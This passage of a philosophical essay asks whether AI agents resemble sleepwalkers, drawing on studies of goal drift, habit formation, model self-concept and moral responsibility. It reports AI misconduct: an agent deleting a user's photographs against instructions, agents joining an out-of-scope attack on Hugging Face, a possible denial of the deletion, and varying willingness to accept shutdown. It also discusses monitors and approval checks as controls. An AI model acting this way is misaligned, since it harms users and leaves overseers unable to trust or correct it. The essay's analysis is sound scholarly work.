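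Training can also change what a model identifies as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open models whether a copy running elsewhere, with the same weights and context, was them. Fewer than 1% of answers were yes. Hao and Ho then trained versions of these models on simple statements about what "I" refers to. Versions that had learned "I am my weights" answered yes 70% of the time, and versions that had learned "I am this running process" never did.

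This also changed the models' answers about what they would accept. When asked to approve a shutdown in which an identical copy would take over, the "weights" versions agreed 74% of the time and the "process" versions 11%. These were multiple-choice answers about hypothetical situations, so they don't show how such models would act. But given the same log and the same information about what happened, a "weights" version might admit to the deletion and a "process" version might deny any part in it. Asking the new session therefore can't settle whether it is the one that deleted the files.

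The judge's last task is to take precautions, and the new session can't do this without help. The woman's decision to cut her dose still had an effect the next night, while the session's apology is lost when the session ends. If the agent has a notes file that later sessions read, it could write down "always ask before deleting", which would be closer to what she did. But a written rule may not be enough, because the original instruction was also in the context window when the agent deleted the photographs.

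### A monitor and a maker

A second model could monitor the first and block the deletion before it happened. This would be more useful than an apology, but the monitor would be less like the waking self, which is absent while the sleepwalker acts. It would be more like a relative who stops the sleepwalker, as Parks's brother did when he caught Parks by the leg at the window. Even if the monitor ran on the same weights as the agent, it would be following the agent's actions from outside and could be wrong about them in ways the agent wasn't.

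The developers come closest to being a full judge, because they can investigate, remember what they found and change the system. Three months after the incident with Paul, somebody independently reported the same fault in OpenClaw, the agent software that Paul's was based on. The project's contributors fixed it by making the program include the character's description on every turn. This precaution works without any agent having to remember anything.

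Developers also supply much of the standard, through the character they train. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a language model doesn't generate its own norms or goals. If they are right, any standard it has must come from someone else. But the developers didn't delete the photographs, even if they are answerable for the deletion, so when they read the log they learn what their product did. None of the candidates clearly has the relation to the act that a sleepwalker has when she wakes and learns that she did something herself.

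| Candidate | Source | Standard | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, for most skills and for the characters from which training built the assistant | No, it can continue any character | No, it doesn't run again after the task |
| Trained assistant | Partly, since training shaped its attitudes but many of its skills are older | The best candidate, though it drifts and a system prompt can replace it | Partly, since it can criticize an act, but it was often in charge when the act happened |
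| Same model with its log | Yes, it has the same weights | Only if it acts differently when put back in the same situation | Mostly in appearance, since it condemns the act but can't make a precaution last without stored notes |
| Monitoring model | No, the agent's skills don't come from it | It applies a standard but isn't how the agent normally acts | Partly, since it can stop the act, but as an outsider |
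| Developers | They made the system, but the skills at work aren't their own | They choose much of it | Yes for investigating and taking precautions, no for recognizing the act as something they did |

### A sleepwalker who never wakes

A sleepwalker may not need a waking self. There seems to be no contradiction in the idea of a woman who has sleepwalked since birth, and who cooks, travels and has a job without ever having been awake. If she counts as a sleepwalker, an AI agent could be one too, even though it never wakes up.

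The description leaves out whether she could wake. If she could, but nobody has ever managed to rouse her, then she has a waking self, and it makes sense to ask what she would think of her life if she woke. But if her brain has no waking state, calling her asleep seems to add nothing. We might as well say that she is awake and has never been able to monitor what she does.

Real sleepwalkers use skills they learned while awake, but a sleepwalker with no waking self must have learned to cook in her sleep, which is strange. A language model makes this easier to believe, because it acquired its skills in training without any obvious period of being awake.

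A sleepwalker's brain stays active while she sleeps. But the computer running a language model can pause for any length of time between two tokens without affecting the text, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. During the pause, the model isn't resting or dreaming, and it has no other state to wake into. Hoel calls what deployed models do "dead-dreaming", although a dreamer can normally wake up.

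The idea of a lifelong sleepwalker therefore keeps the word but loses much of its meaning. An agent may lack some of the capacities for self-monitoring that we would expect in a person who did the same work, without having lost them or fallen below its own normal condition. The weak version of the argument still holds, since it needs only real sleepwalkers as a counterexample. The strong version says that the agent is in the sleepwalker's condition, so it fails, at least for an agent that never had those capacities.

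Some agents may have something like a waking self. *Latent Introspection* found that accurate information in the prompt made a model far better at reporting planted thoughts, so the model had an ability it wasn't using. That is a little like a sleepwalker who could wake but never has. To find out whether an agent has lapsed or lacks the ability to check itself, we could try to rouse it with a reminder. Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder of how the assistant should behave, and nearly all the models they measured returned to their usual manner. But their control tests suggest that the reminder may have worked as a general reset of style, which wouldn't necessarily mean the models had started checking what they do. If a reminder reliably restored the checking too, we could fairly call the failure a lapse. If no reminder did, someone would have to train the capacity into the model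 or build the check around it.

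## Does it matter that AI behavior comes from training and not from habit?

On a common view, sleepwalkers carry out routines that they learned while awake, such as Levy's action scripts. Researchers dispute how flexible sleepwalking can be, and this view has trouble explaining the midnight emails. An AI agent's behavior comes from training, not from years of getting ready for school or driving home, so it may have no habits to rely on, and the analogy may fail here.

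In psychology, a habit is a learned response that persists even when the person no longer wants its outcome. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes habitual behavior as "relatively insensitive to the value of behavioral goals" and contrasts it with goal-directed behavior, in which actions are chosen for their outcomes. This definition doesn't mention where the response came from, so a trained system could have habits too.

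### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists test for habits with a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar. The experimenters then make the rat stop wanting sugar, for example by making it ill after it eats some away from the lever. They put it back at the lever but deliver no sugar, so it has to rely on what it already knows rather than on tasting the sugar again. If it was pressing because it wanted sugar, it should press much less from the start. If it presses as much as before, pressing has become a habit. In the classic experiments, rats with a lot of practice were more likely to keep pressing.

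One explanation is that the brain can work out what an action is worth in two ways. The habitual way is to store a single number for the action, its cached value Q, and to adjust it after each attempt:

new Q = Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each attempt moves the stored value. Suppose Q is 8, a is 0.1, and the reward is now 0. After one press the value is 8 + 0.1(0 − 8) = 7.2, and after two it is 6.48. Each press leaves nine-tenths of the previous value, so after n presses the value is 8 × 0.9ⁿ, or 1.08 after 19 presses and 0.97 after 20. If the animal gives up once the value drops below 1, it will press 20 times without a reward before stopping.

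The other way is to plan from a model of outcomes. An animal that plans this way knows that pressing produces sugar and that sugar is now worth nothing, so it stops without pressing again. An animal relying on the cached value can't do this, because that value contains no record of why pressing was worth 8.

This test would be hard to run on a sleepwalker, but Levy's account implies that she would fail it. She would keep following her script after its outcome had lost its value, because information about the change would never reach the script.

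### How training forms an agent's behavior

Training starts with predicting text. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of the prompt "Elephants don't play", which ChatGPT continues with "chess". The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This stage does not reward the model for pursuing a goal. But the text describes a great many human routines, so an agent may acquire routines that people practiced.

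In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of the action sequences that scored well. In a common version, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on R − b, where R is the attempt's reward and b is the average reward for that task. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times, and two attempts pass the tests and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0. The average is 0.25, so R − b is 0.75 for the passing attempts and −0.25 for the failing ones. Training then makes every step in a passing attempt somewhat more probable, including steps that did nothing useful.

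This is a lot like forming a habit, because both rules compare the reward with what was expected and neither stores a reason. Developers then usually freeze the weights, which amounts to setting a to zero. If an agent's behavior depended only on its weights, it would be worse off than the rat that still had twenty useless presses to make, because the value would never change from 8.

But the output also depends on the context, which changes at every step. After an agent reads "we don't need the report any more", the same weights can produce a different action. Training could therefore have produced a fixed response, or a general procedure for reading the current goal and choosing actions that serve it. When the goals in training vary a lot, reward should favor the general procedure, since a fixed response would fail most of the tasks. So we can't tell whether an agent has habits just by knowing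 that reward shaped it.

Models with fixed weights can sometimes change their behavior very quickly. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a game in which the correct responses reversed without warning. In some sessions, both people and models got the first response after the reversal wrong, then recovered immediately. This is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the sessions, by whether the response after the first error was better than chance. Still, slow adjustment of a cached value would not produce such a recovery.

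*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found much less flexibility in Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments to imitate human participants. Centaur chose between two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time. After 50 trials, the researchers swapped the odds. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the machine that had paid out more often, and in some runs it didn't shift at all.

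### Changing the goal in mid-task

An agent normally receives no reward while people are using it, so researchers can't make its reward less appealing the way they can spoil sugar. The closest equivalent is to remove the goal that made its actions worth doing. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated investment fund. The agent ran for 15 steps with a system prompt that set the goal of maximizing profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions and ran the agent for ten more steps. The two goals required different stocks, so the agent couldn't serve both.

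The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as an agent that plans from outcomes would. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept buying for profit. Mixed strategies were extremely rare. Menon and colleagues suggest that the agents that persisted either weren't aware of the change or chose to follow the earlier context.

Nobody told the model that its system prompt had changed, and this matters. An employee whose written instructions changed overnight might also carry on as before, and we wouldn't say that she was acting out of habit. But she would have had to reread her instructions to find out, while the model received the new prompt as input at every step, and the new prompt still didn't guide its behavior.

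When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it usually did switch. This suggests that the standard version had the ability and wasn't using it, which makes the failure look more like a lapse than a missing capacity. (Ten steps is a short test, however. In the worked case, the cached value would still be about 2.8 after ten trials, so some of these agents might have changed course later.)

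An earlier study gives better evidence of something like habit formation. In the same kind of simulated fund, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a temporary goal and told them to return to the main one once they met a certain condition. The longer an agent had pursued the temporary goal, the more it tended to persist with it afterwards. Agents were also better at no longer buying the old stocks than at selling the ones they already held, despite instructions to sell.

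Arike and colleagues tested why practice had this effect. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the persistence disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past actions with random strings, agents became more likely to go wrong as the number of these examples grew. They seemed to be copying the earlier pattern. The researchers call this only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The four models they tested are now old, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly persisted at all.

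If the explanation is right, an AI agent can acquire something like a habit within a single task, even one it never practiced, while its weights stay the same. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, run the fund until it was pursuing the wrong goal, then had other models take over with its record in their context. Several models that had resisted the same pressures when they started fresh now continued GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered, so the effect depends a lot on the setting.

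More recent models still have trouble with instructions that no longer apply. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary tasks into conversations in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. They kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade. All eight models did worse in these conversations than when they received the final version of the task in one message. Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 59.2% of the tasks when it received them in one message and 18.4% in the hardest conversations.

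Long conversations alone don't explain this. Control conversations with the same number of turns but no changes of mind averaged 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while the matching conversations with changes scored 0.469. Zhang and colleagues then gave a model an exact list of the requirements still in force. Its average rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well short of 0.778. Even a correct statement of the current goal didn't fully make up for the old conversation in the context. This may be because a requirement can shape a plan that remains after the user withdraws the requirement.

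In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found that GPT-5.5's score on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six changes to what the user wanted. On software tasks, it fell only from 86% to 80%. Some of these changes only supplied a missing detail, so part of the drop must come from having to piece the task together rather than from continuing to pursue an old goal.

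Some persistence comes from a model's weights instead. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that models sometimes overrode simple but unusual instructions and solved a familiar version of the problem they had been given. This is like meaning to stop at the pharmacy but driving straight home out of habit. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents drift from their instructions more easily in some directions than in others, and identified preferences learned in training as one factor.

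That last kind of persistence need not be a habit. Suppose an agent has learned to protect private data and resists a new instruction to publish it. It fails the test because its behavior continues after the goal changes, but it might be acting on something it values more than the instruction. The rat experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters can be fairly confident that sugar was all the rat wanted. To call an agent's persistence habitual, we would need evidence that the action no longer serves *any* goal the agent has.

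### Unfamiliar games and Searle's argument

The patients Searle discussed could continue a familiar activity during a seizure but seemed to lose the flexibility of conscious behavior. If behavior without self-monitoring is limited to routine, an agent that doesn't monitor itself should do badly at anything new.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this prediction. Its simple turn-based games come with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and discover the goal. Chollet (2026), who introduced it, reported that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, so at that point the prediction looked quite good.

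It has looked much worse since September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, and in a run with that harness it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

So either Astra monitors itself to some extent, or a system can go beyond routine without monitoring itself. There is decent evidence that Astra monitors its progress. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses, and Astra used them to record objects, rules and unfinished plans. One note gave the turn number, the player's position, which way the player was facing and that it was carrying nothing. In another setup that let it write software, Astra built a tool to compare its predictions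 with what happened in the game.

The difference between the two scores supports the same conclusion. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, and Astra did far better with it at every level of reasoning effort. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the information it could carry forward. Other developers have built the checking into the program around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Retrodict, which must show that a proposed rule fits the recorded history of the game before making any moves based on that rule.

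One could also reply that Astra's success reflects its vast training. Although the games may be new, the model has learned from huge amounts of text about puzzles and games, and exploring an unknown game while writing down its rules might itself be a routine. That may well be true, but if working out an unfamiliar situation counts as a routine, then so would learning chess while sleepwalking, and the claim that unmonitored behavior is confined to routine would exclude almost nothing.

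Searle's argument is still reasonable as a description of people having seizures, because Astra's behavior doesn't show how human brains achieve flexibility. It is harder to defend as a general rule that flexible behavior requires consciousness. Astra is a counterexample to that rule if it isn't conscious, which nobody has established. Searle couldn't easily reply that Astra is conscious, since he also argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. He would have to give up the rule, give up his claim about programs, or deny that learning to play an unfamiliar game is real flexibility.

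The claim that flexibility requires some *monitoring* is better supported, since Astra kept careful track of what it was doing. But these games test only part of self-monitoring. ARC Prize points out that their rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. A player has no wider goals to check moves against and never has a reason to stop playing. An agent could excel at these games and still not notice that a task had become harmful, or notice and carry on.

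### Who arranges the stop?

People often judge each other for what they do automatically, such as driving carelessly on a familiar road, but not for what they do while sleepwalking. Levy and Bayne (2004), in *Doing without deliberation*, ask whether this difference is justified. Wigley (2007), in *Automaticity, consciousness and moral responsibility*, explains that the difference is puzzling because in both cases the person lacks access to information that might help her avoid doing harm.

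Wigley answers that a person acting automatically can arrange in advance when the behavior starts and what will interrupt it, while a sleepwalker can't. A commuter decides to drive home before she lets her mind wander, and she can set herself to pay attention at the school crossing. Parks couldn't decide on Saturday evening that he would get up and drive that night, or that a cry would make him stop. Hiding his car keys would have put an obstacle in his way, but it wouldn't have changed what he responded to once he was moving. Wigley concludes that we can sometimes hold people responsible for automatic behavior, depending on the quality of their will.

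This distinction depends on who sets the conditions for starting and stopping, not on whether the behavior came from habit or training. For an AI agent, several parties usually set those conditions. The user starts the task and can say when to stop. The company that builds the agent's program can limit the number of steps or require approval before a risky command. The model's developer can train it to ask when it is unsure.

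Instructions given in advance are not always enough. In the simulated fund, the system prompt told the agents when to drop the temporary goal. In one example, the agent was to drop it once the fund's assets passed 5 billion dollars, and it had to check the figure itself. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested consistently recognized when the goal had changed, but some of them didn't fully act on it. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, they often put new money into the right stocks while keeping the wrong ones. A required approval is more dependable, because the program can block a file deletion whatever the model writes, but it covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw.

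Users can also interrupt an agent while it works, whereas the sleepwalking boy's family could not interrupt him by calling his name. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting agents get about 60% of the way through a website task and then sending them a correction. Agents that never received the correction almost always failed. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 completed just over half of the tasks, mostly within about ten or fifteen further actions. The other models did worse, so an agent can take in a correction and still fail the task.

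An agent could also make the arrangement itself, for example by writing "stop if the total goes over budget" into its plan before it starts buying supplies, and then keeping to it. That would be closer to what the commuter does, because the same system would set the condition and act under it. It would count for less if the agent wrote the line only because a user or a system prompt had asked for one. We could test this by giving agents tasks with a foreseeable danger and no advice about stopping, then checking whether they set their own condition and whether it stops them when the danger arises.

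## Why is a sleepwalker excused, and would the same reason excuse an AI system?

If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of spite, but you will resent it far less. The philosopher P. F. Strawson used this example in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) to argue that resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are "reactive attitudes", meaning reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that other people show us. He then considered the pleas people offer to prevent resentment, and what we have to believe about a person when we accept one.

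### Three kinds of plea

Strawson put the pleas into two groups and split the second in two, which gives three kinds:

1. *Pleas about the act*, such as "He hadn't realized" or "He was pushed". We still see him as a fully responsible person, but we conclude that this injury didn't come from ill will.
2. *Pleas about his state at the time*, such as "He wasn't himself" or "He was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion". We accept that a normal person was in an abnormal state, and we suspend our resentment for what he did in it.
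3. *Pleas about the person in general*, such as "He's only a child", or that he has a severe mental illness. We stop treating him as a candidate for resentment at all, at least for now.

Philosophers now usually call the first kind of plea an excuse and the other two exemptions. According to the Open University's notes on the lecture, with an excuse we excuse the action but not the agent. Everyday English uses "excuse" for all three, so it isn't obvious which one we mean when we say a sleepwalker has an excuse.

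Strawson thought that when we exempt someone in the third way, we tend to take what he called the objective attitude toward them. We see them as somebody to manage, treat or train. We may fear, pity or even in some ways love them, but we can't resent or forgive them. We can talk to them, but we can only pretend to reason with them.

Sleepwalking seems to fit the second kind of plea, because post-hypnotic suggestion is the closest of Strawson's examples to it. This classification is a reconstruction, not Strawson's own. You could also plead that Parks hadn't realized whom he was attacking, which is the first kind, but that would leave out most of what was wrong with him. A man who treads on your hand by accident cares about not hurting you the whole time and just doesn't see your hand, whereas Parks's affection for his mother-in-law apparently had no influence on him during the attack.

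Strawson said little about the second kind of plea, but he did give a reason for accepting it. We usually deal with a person when he is under normal stresses, so we don't feel the same way towards him when he acts under abnormal ones. This reason applies only if the person has a normal state to compare with the abnormal one. A family may steer a sleepwalker back to bed without trying to reason with her, but they can reason with her again once she wakes.

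The sleepwalker's plea would apply to an AI agent only if the agent also had a normal state in which it was responsible. None of the candidates for an AI's waking self is clearly such a state. So the agent seems to belong either with the child or outside the scheme, with things like hurricanes that need no plea because nobody expected goodwill from them. A child differs from a hurricane because we expect her to become responsible, and treating her as partly responsible helps bring that about.

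It is hard to say which of these an AI agent resembles more. People may well resent an agent that chats, promises and apologizes, but they also get angry with printers, so their reaction doesn't settle the question. Neither does a plea that sounds like an ordinary excuse. Suppose a developer says, "The instruction had dropped out of its context window, so the agent didn't know." This is an excuse if the agent is the kind of thing we can blame. Otherwise it is just an explanation, like a mechanic's report that the brakes failed because of a leak.

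Strawson's lecture, which is mainly about determinism, gives a reason not to exempt all AI systems just because their training and inputs determine what they do. He pointed out that we exempt a severely disturbed person because he can't take part in ordinary relationships, for example because his picture of reality is pure fantasy, and not because we think his behavior in particular has causes. So if AI systems are exempt for the reason that some people are, it must be because of something they can't do.

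### Having a capacity and using it

A concert pianist who is fast asleep has the capacity to play the piano but can't use it now. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) draws the same distinction for moral agency. A moral agent, in this paper, is roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Consciousness might be necessary for *having* that capacity, so that only conscious beings could be moral agents, or for *exercising* it, so that a moral agent has to be conscious of certain things on a particular occasion.

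Parks had the capacity and wasn't exercising it. With an AI agent, we don't know whether it has the capacity in the first place. This causes trouble for a tempting argument, which goes like this:

1. A sleepwalker who hurts someone isn't to blame.
2. She isn't to blame because she wasn't monitoring what she was doing.
3. An AI agent that deleted someone's photographs wasn't monitoring what it was doing either.
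4. So the AI agent isn't to blame.

Philosophers disagree about the second step, as Levy does with King and Carruthers, but even if some version of it is right, it only explains why someone who would otherwise be to blame isn't. The AI agent may not be to blame either, but these premises don't establish that. Somebody would first need to show that the agent has the capacity for moral agency. Without that capacity, it was never a candidate for blame, and monitoring every step would not have changed that.

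The comparison can also mislead us into thinking that reliable self-monitoring would be enough to make an AI agent answerable for its actions. Waking makes a sleepwalker answerable for what she does next because she already meets the other requirements for responsibility, which an AI agent may not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognized that the attack was out of scope, so the sleepwalker's excuse doesn't apply to them. But they deserve blame only if they also meet those other requirements.

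Semler's distinction also limits what sleepwalkers can teach us about consciousness. If Parks couldn't exercise his moral agency that night because he wasn't conscious of what he was doing, that would show that people need consciousness to exercise moral agency. It wouldn't show that every possible moral agent does, just as a fish's inability to breathe out of water doesn't show that all breathing requires water.

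Some AI agents seem to have abilities they aren't using, which makes them a bit more like the sleeping pianist. But those abilities, such as responding to a changed goal, are only a small part of moral agency, and philosophers disagree about what the rest is.

### Does a moral reason have to be felt?

If self-monitoring were the only thing missing from current systems, an AI agent that had all three capacities for self-monitoring and used them reliably would be fully responsible for what it did, even if it felt nothing.

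Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, would say that it isn't responsible. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experience. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and argues that today's algorithms are something like moral zombies. They affect who gets hired or jailed, but there is nothing it is like to be them. Her argument has three main steps:

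1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, you have to know from experience what pain is.
2. Something that feels nothing can't value anything. Its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for how much each one weighs.
3. Something that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz says that the woman's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a *reason*, because the robot has no desires and no idea what it is like for your arms to hurt. On this view, the careful agent is very good at checking its actions against a list, and better monitoring would make the checking more accurate without giving the agent values.

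Véliz also says that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it, and that algorithms can't assess the goals people give them. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on ads for payday loans. That software certainly doesn't assess whether it should do this. But a user can often change what an AI agent does by giving it a reason, and in July one agent stayed out of the attack after writing that the activity was malicious.

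These examples don't show that a language model cares about anything. But responding to an argument is something a system does, and Véliz's zombies behave exactly as we do, so they would respond to arguments too. An inability to respond therefore can't be what makes them unfit for moral agency, and her case against the careful agent depends on her claims about pain and valuing.

Semler rejects those claims. She imagines that a group of philosophers and computer scientists has to build a moral agent without felt experience, and she asks what it would lack. She accepts that it needs access consciousness, which makes information available for reasoning and memory, and then considers four capacities.

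Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but these needn't feel like anything. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but she probably doesn't feel that belief.

Pain looks like the hardest of the *moral concepts* for a machine to have. Semler points out that when we think about someone else's pain, we don't use the concept of how pain feels from the inside. A machine could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. It would lack part of the concept, but nobody has a complete grasp of any concept.

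*Responsiveness to moral reasons* has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will hurt nobody. To be responsive, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. Semler argues that a machine could do all of this without feelings.

Semler describes *moral understanding* using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as explaining in your own words why something is wrong and working out whether a similar act would be wrong for a similar reason. These abilities go beyond following rules because they involve reasoning and applying ideas in new situations. Semler sees nothing in them that requires experience.

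The main disagreement is about the last of these. Véliz grants that you needn't have felt every kind of pain to understand other people's, but she thinks you need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that a little experience gives us little understanding of what others feel. If Mel has only ever been sad in ordinary ways, she can't claim on that basis to understand what depression is like. And we know why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we can't imagine what it feels.

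These examples show that we can understand a wrong without having had the particular experience involved, but not that we could understand it with no experience at all, because everyone in them has felt something. Semler acknowledges this and calls her claim somewhat speculative. She makes a stronger point when she challenges Véliz to explain how a little experience of pain helps with morality in general. It isn't clear, for example, how knowing what a burn feels like would help you see that it is wrong to break a secret promise to someone who has died.

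Semler and Véliz disagree partly about what it means to want something, and watching the agent more closely would not settle that part of the dispute. Semler follows a common view that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. On that view, the careful agent wants people to be safe, provided that this goal actually guides its actions. Véliz ties valuing to feeling, so on her view the same agent wants nothing.

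If Semler is right, the careful agent could be a moral agent, but self-monitoring alone wouldn't make it one. The goals it checks its actions against would have to include moral considerations, which it would have to treat as reasons. An agent whose only goal was a passing score wouldn't qualify, however well it monitored itself. Semler says that simple chatbots aren't moral agents and that there is a long way to go before any AI system is.

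### Knowing who did it

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also doubt that feeling is what matters, but they find a different obstacle. On their account, a responsible agent must be able to detect what matters in a situation, such as someone drowning, and respond to it, for example by calling for help. It must also be aware of what it is doing, whether this is right or wrong, what will follow, and what it could do instead. They see no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't be aware of the last three. The obstacle is the first, because being aware of what you are doing includes being aware that *you* are the one doing it.

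They illustrate this with Marta, who takes a COVID-19 test that changes the color of an infected person's nose. A trick of the light makes her think her nose hasn't changed, so she goes to the cinema. On the way, she hears a neighbor shout that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realize that the neighbor means her, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong without knowing that she herself is. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think she isn't responsible.

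A system could know every fact about its surroundings and still not know which part of them it is. In one thought experiment, two robots are in a room, one talking and one beeping, and each knows everything about the room as seen from outside. The talking robot knows that one robot is talking and the other is beeping, but not which of them it is. The new leader in the AI Village waited an hour for the leader to arrive, and seems to have been in this position. A prompt can contain the words "you are the leader", but the model still has to take "you" to mean itself.

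The careful agent has this awareness by definition, so on their view nothing obvious stands in the way of its being responsible. But philosophers disagree about whether anything could have this awareness without experience. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller mention three views:

- Some philosophers explain it through conscious experience. If they are right, the careful agent is impossible, because anything that really recognized its acts as its own would have to feel something.
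- Others explain it without assuming consciousness. Sebastián bases it on the way living things work to keep themselves going. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't do this too, though current AI agents depend on others for electricity and repairs.
- A few deny that it is a special kind of awareness at all. If they are right, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say, our usual reluctance to see AI systems as moral agents isn't justified.

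Véliz would reject a test of this sort, though she argues against a slightly different idea, that moral agency consists in identifying with your own desires and actions. If you are normally calm but one day scream at your partner, you may not identify with what you did, but you are still a moral agent. She is right, but in that case you know that you are the one screaming. Marta and the sleepwalker who tried to pull an attacker's hands off his wife's neck lack this more basic knowledge.

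Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also note that someone can be responsible for an act even if she stops existing immediately afterwards. So if an AI agent's session ends after it deletes the photographs, that doesn't by itself show that nobody was responsible for the deletion.

They are less convincing about whether AI systems could understand why wrong acts are wrong. They argue that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation on almost any topic and so might be able to hold a moral one. But fluent talk about right and wrong, such as the new session's apology for the deleted photographs, is weak evidence that a system understands why an act is wrong.

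### Is there any point in blaming something that feels nothing?

Even if the careful agent understands moral reasons and knows that it is the one acting, there may be no sensible way to blame it. *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* (Bernáth, 2021) defines a responsible agent as one that somebody could, in principle, appropriately blame. Bernáth adopts the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that blame is closely tied to punishment, and that you can't punish something that can't suffer.

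Bernáth asks us to imagine blaming a woman who replies that she sees why we are angry and will act better in future, but feels no guilt or shame. He thinks we would be baffled. We might wonder why we had blamed her at all, when we could just have explained what was wrong. If she had done something truly evil, we would still want her to feel bad about it.

People already explain mistakes to AI agents and hope they do better, much as Bernáth suggests dealing with this woman. If blame has to hurt, the careful agent can't be blamed, however well it monitors itself. But people who have been wronged also want the wrongdoer to admit it and stop, and an agent could do both without feeling anything. Bernáth's example shows that something would be missing, but what remained might still count as blame.

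Semler's answer is similar. She accepts that praise meant to make someone happy would be out of place with an agent that can't be happy, but she thinks such an agent could still deserve praise because it acted for a moral reason. She also says her argument won't convince people whose theories of responsibility give feelings a central role, and she lists Strawson among them.

Most of Bernáth's paper is about a popular argument on the other side, which he calls the Extension Argument. He finds complete versions of it in the work of Daniel Dennett and Jaap Hage:

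1. Nothing that matters to responsibility separates people from highly developed machines that lack experience.
2. If so, we should decide whether to hold people or machines responsible by asking whether doing so has good results.
3. It could turn out that holding such machines responsible has good results overall.
4. If holding something responsible has good results overall, then it is responsible.
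5. So it could turn out that machines without experience are responsible.

Hage supports the first premise by claiming that felt experience has no effect on the physical world, a view Huxley illustrated by comparing consciousness to a steam whistle that has no effect on the engine. Bernáth replies that the same reasoning would count against the existence of experience, since science doesn't explain how the brain produces experience any better than it explains how experience could move a hand.

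A defender could say we know from our own case that experience exists, but it seems just as obvious from our own case that pain makes us pull a hand away after we hit a finger with a hammer. A defender who denied that experience exists would have trouble with the other premises, because good results usually include people feeling better.

Bernáth also doubts that we could ever find out whether holding machines responsible does more good than harm, since philosophers haven't even settled whether holding people responsible does.

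The fourth premise has the most obvious problem. Bernáth points out that we decide whether somebody was responsible for something by asking what happened at the time or before, not what will happen if we blame him. Suppose, as a counterexample, that blaming sleepwalkers for what they did at night would make everybody more careful to get enough sleep, and that this would save lives. By the fourth premise, Parks would then be responsible for the killing, even if he had no idea what he was doing.

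Bernáth concludes only that the case for responsible machines without experience isn't strong enough, not that such machines are impossible. His criticisms don't apply to Semler's argument, which doesn't assume that blame has good results or that experience has no effects. So the careful agent might still be responsible, but not because treating it as responsible would be useful.

Bernáth suggests that people who want to argue that machines can be responsible should try an argument based on Strawson, on which a community's practices may determine who is responsible. If people spontaneously came to blame AI agents as they blame one another, those agents would be responsible whatever was going on inside them. Bernáth warns that this might not help with machines that lack conscious experience, because we may be unable to blame something in this way without seeing it as conscious.

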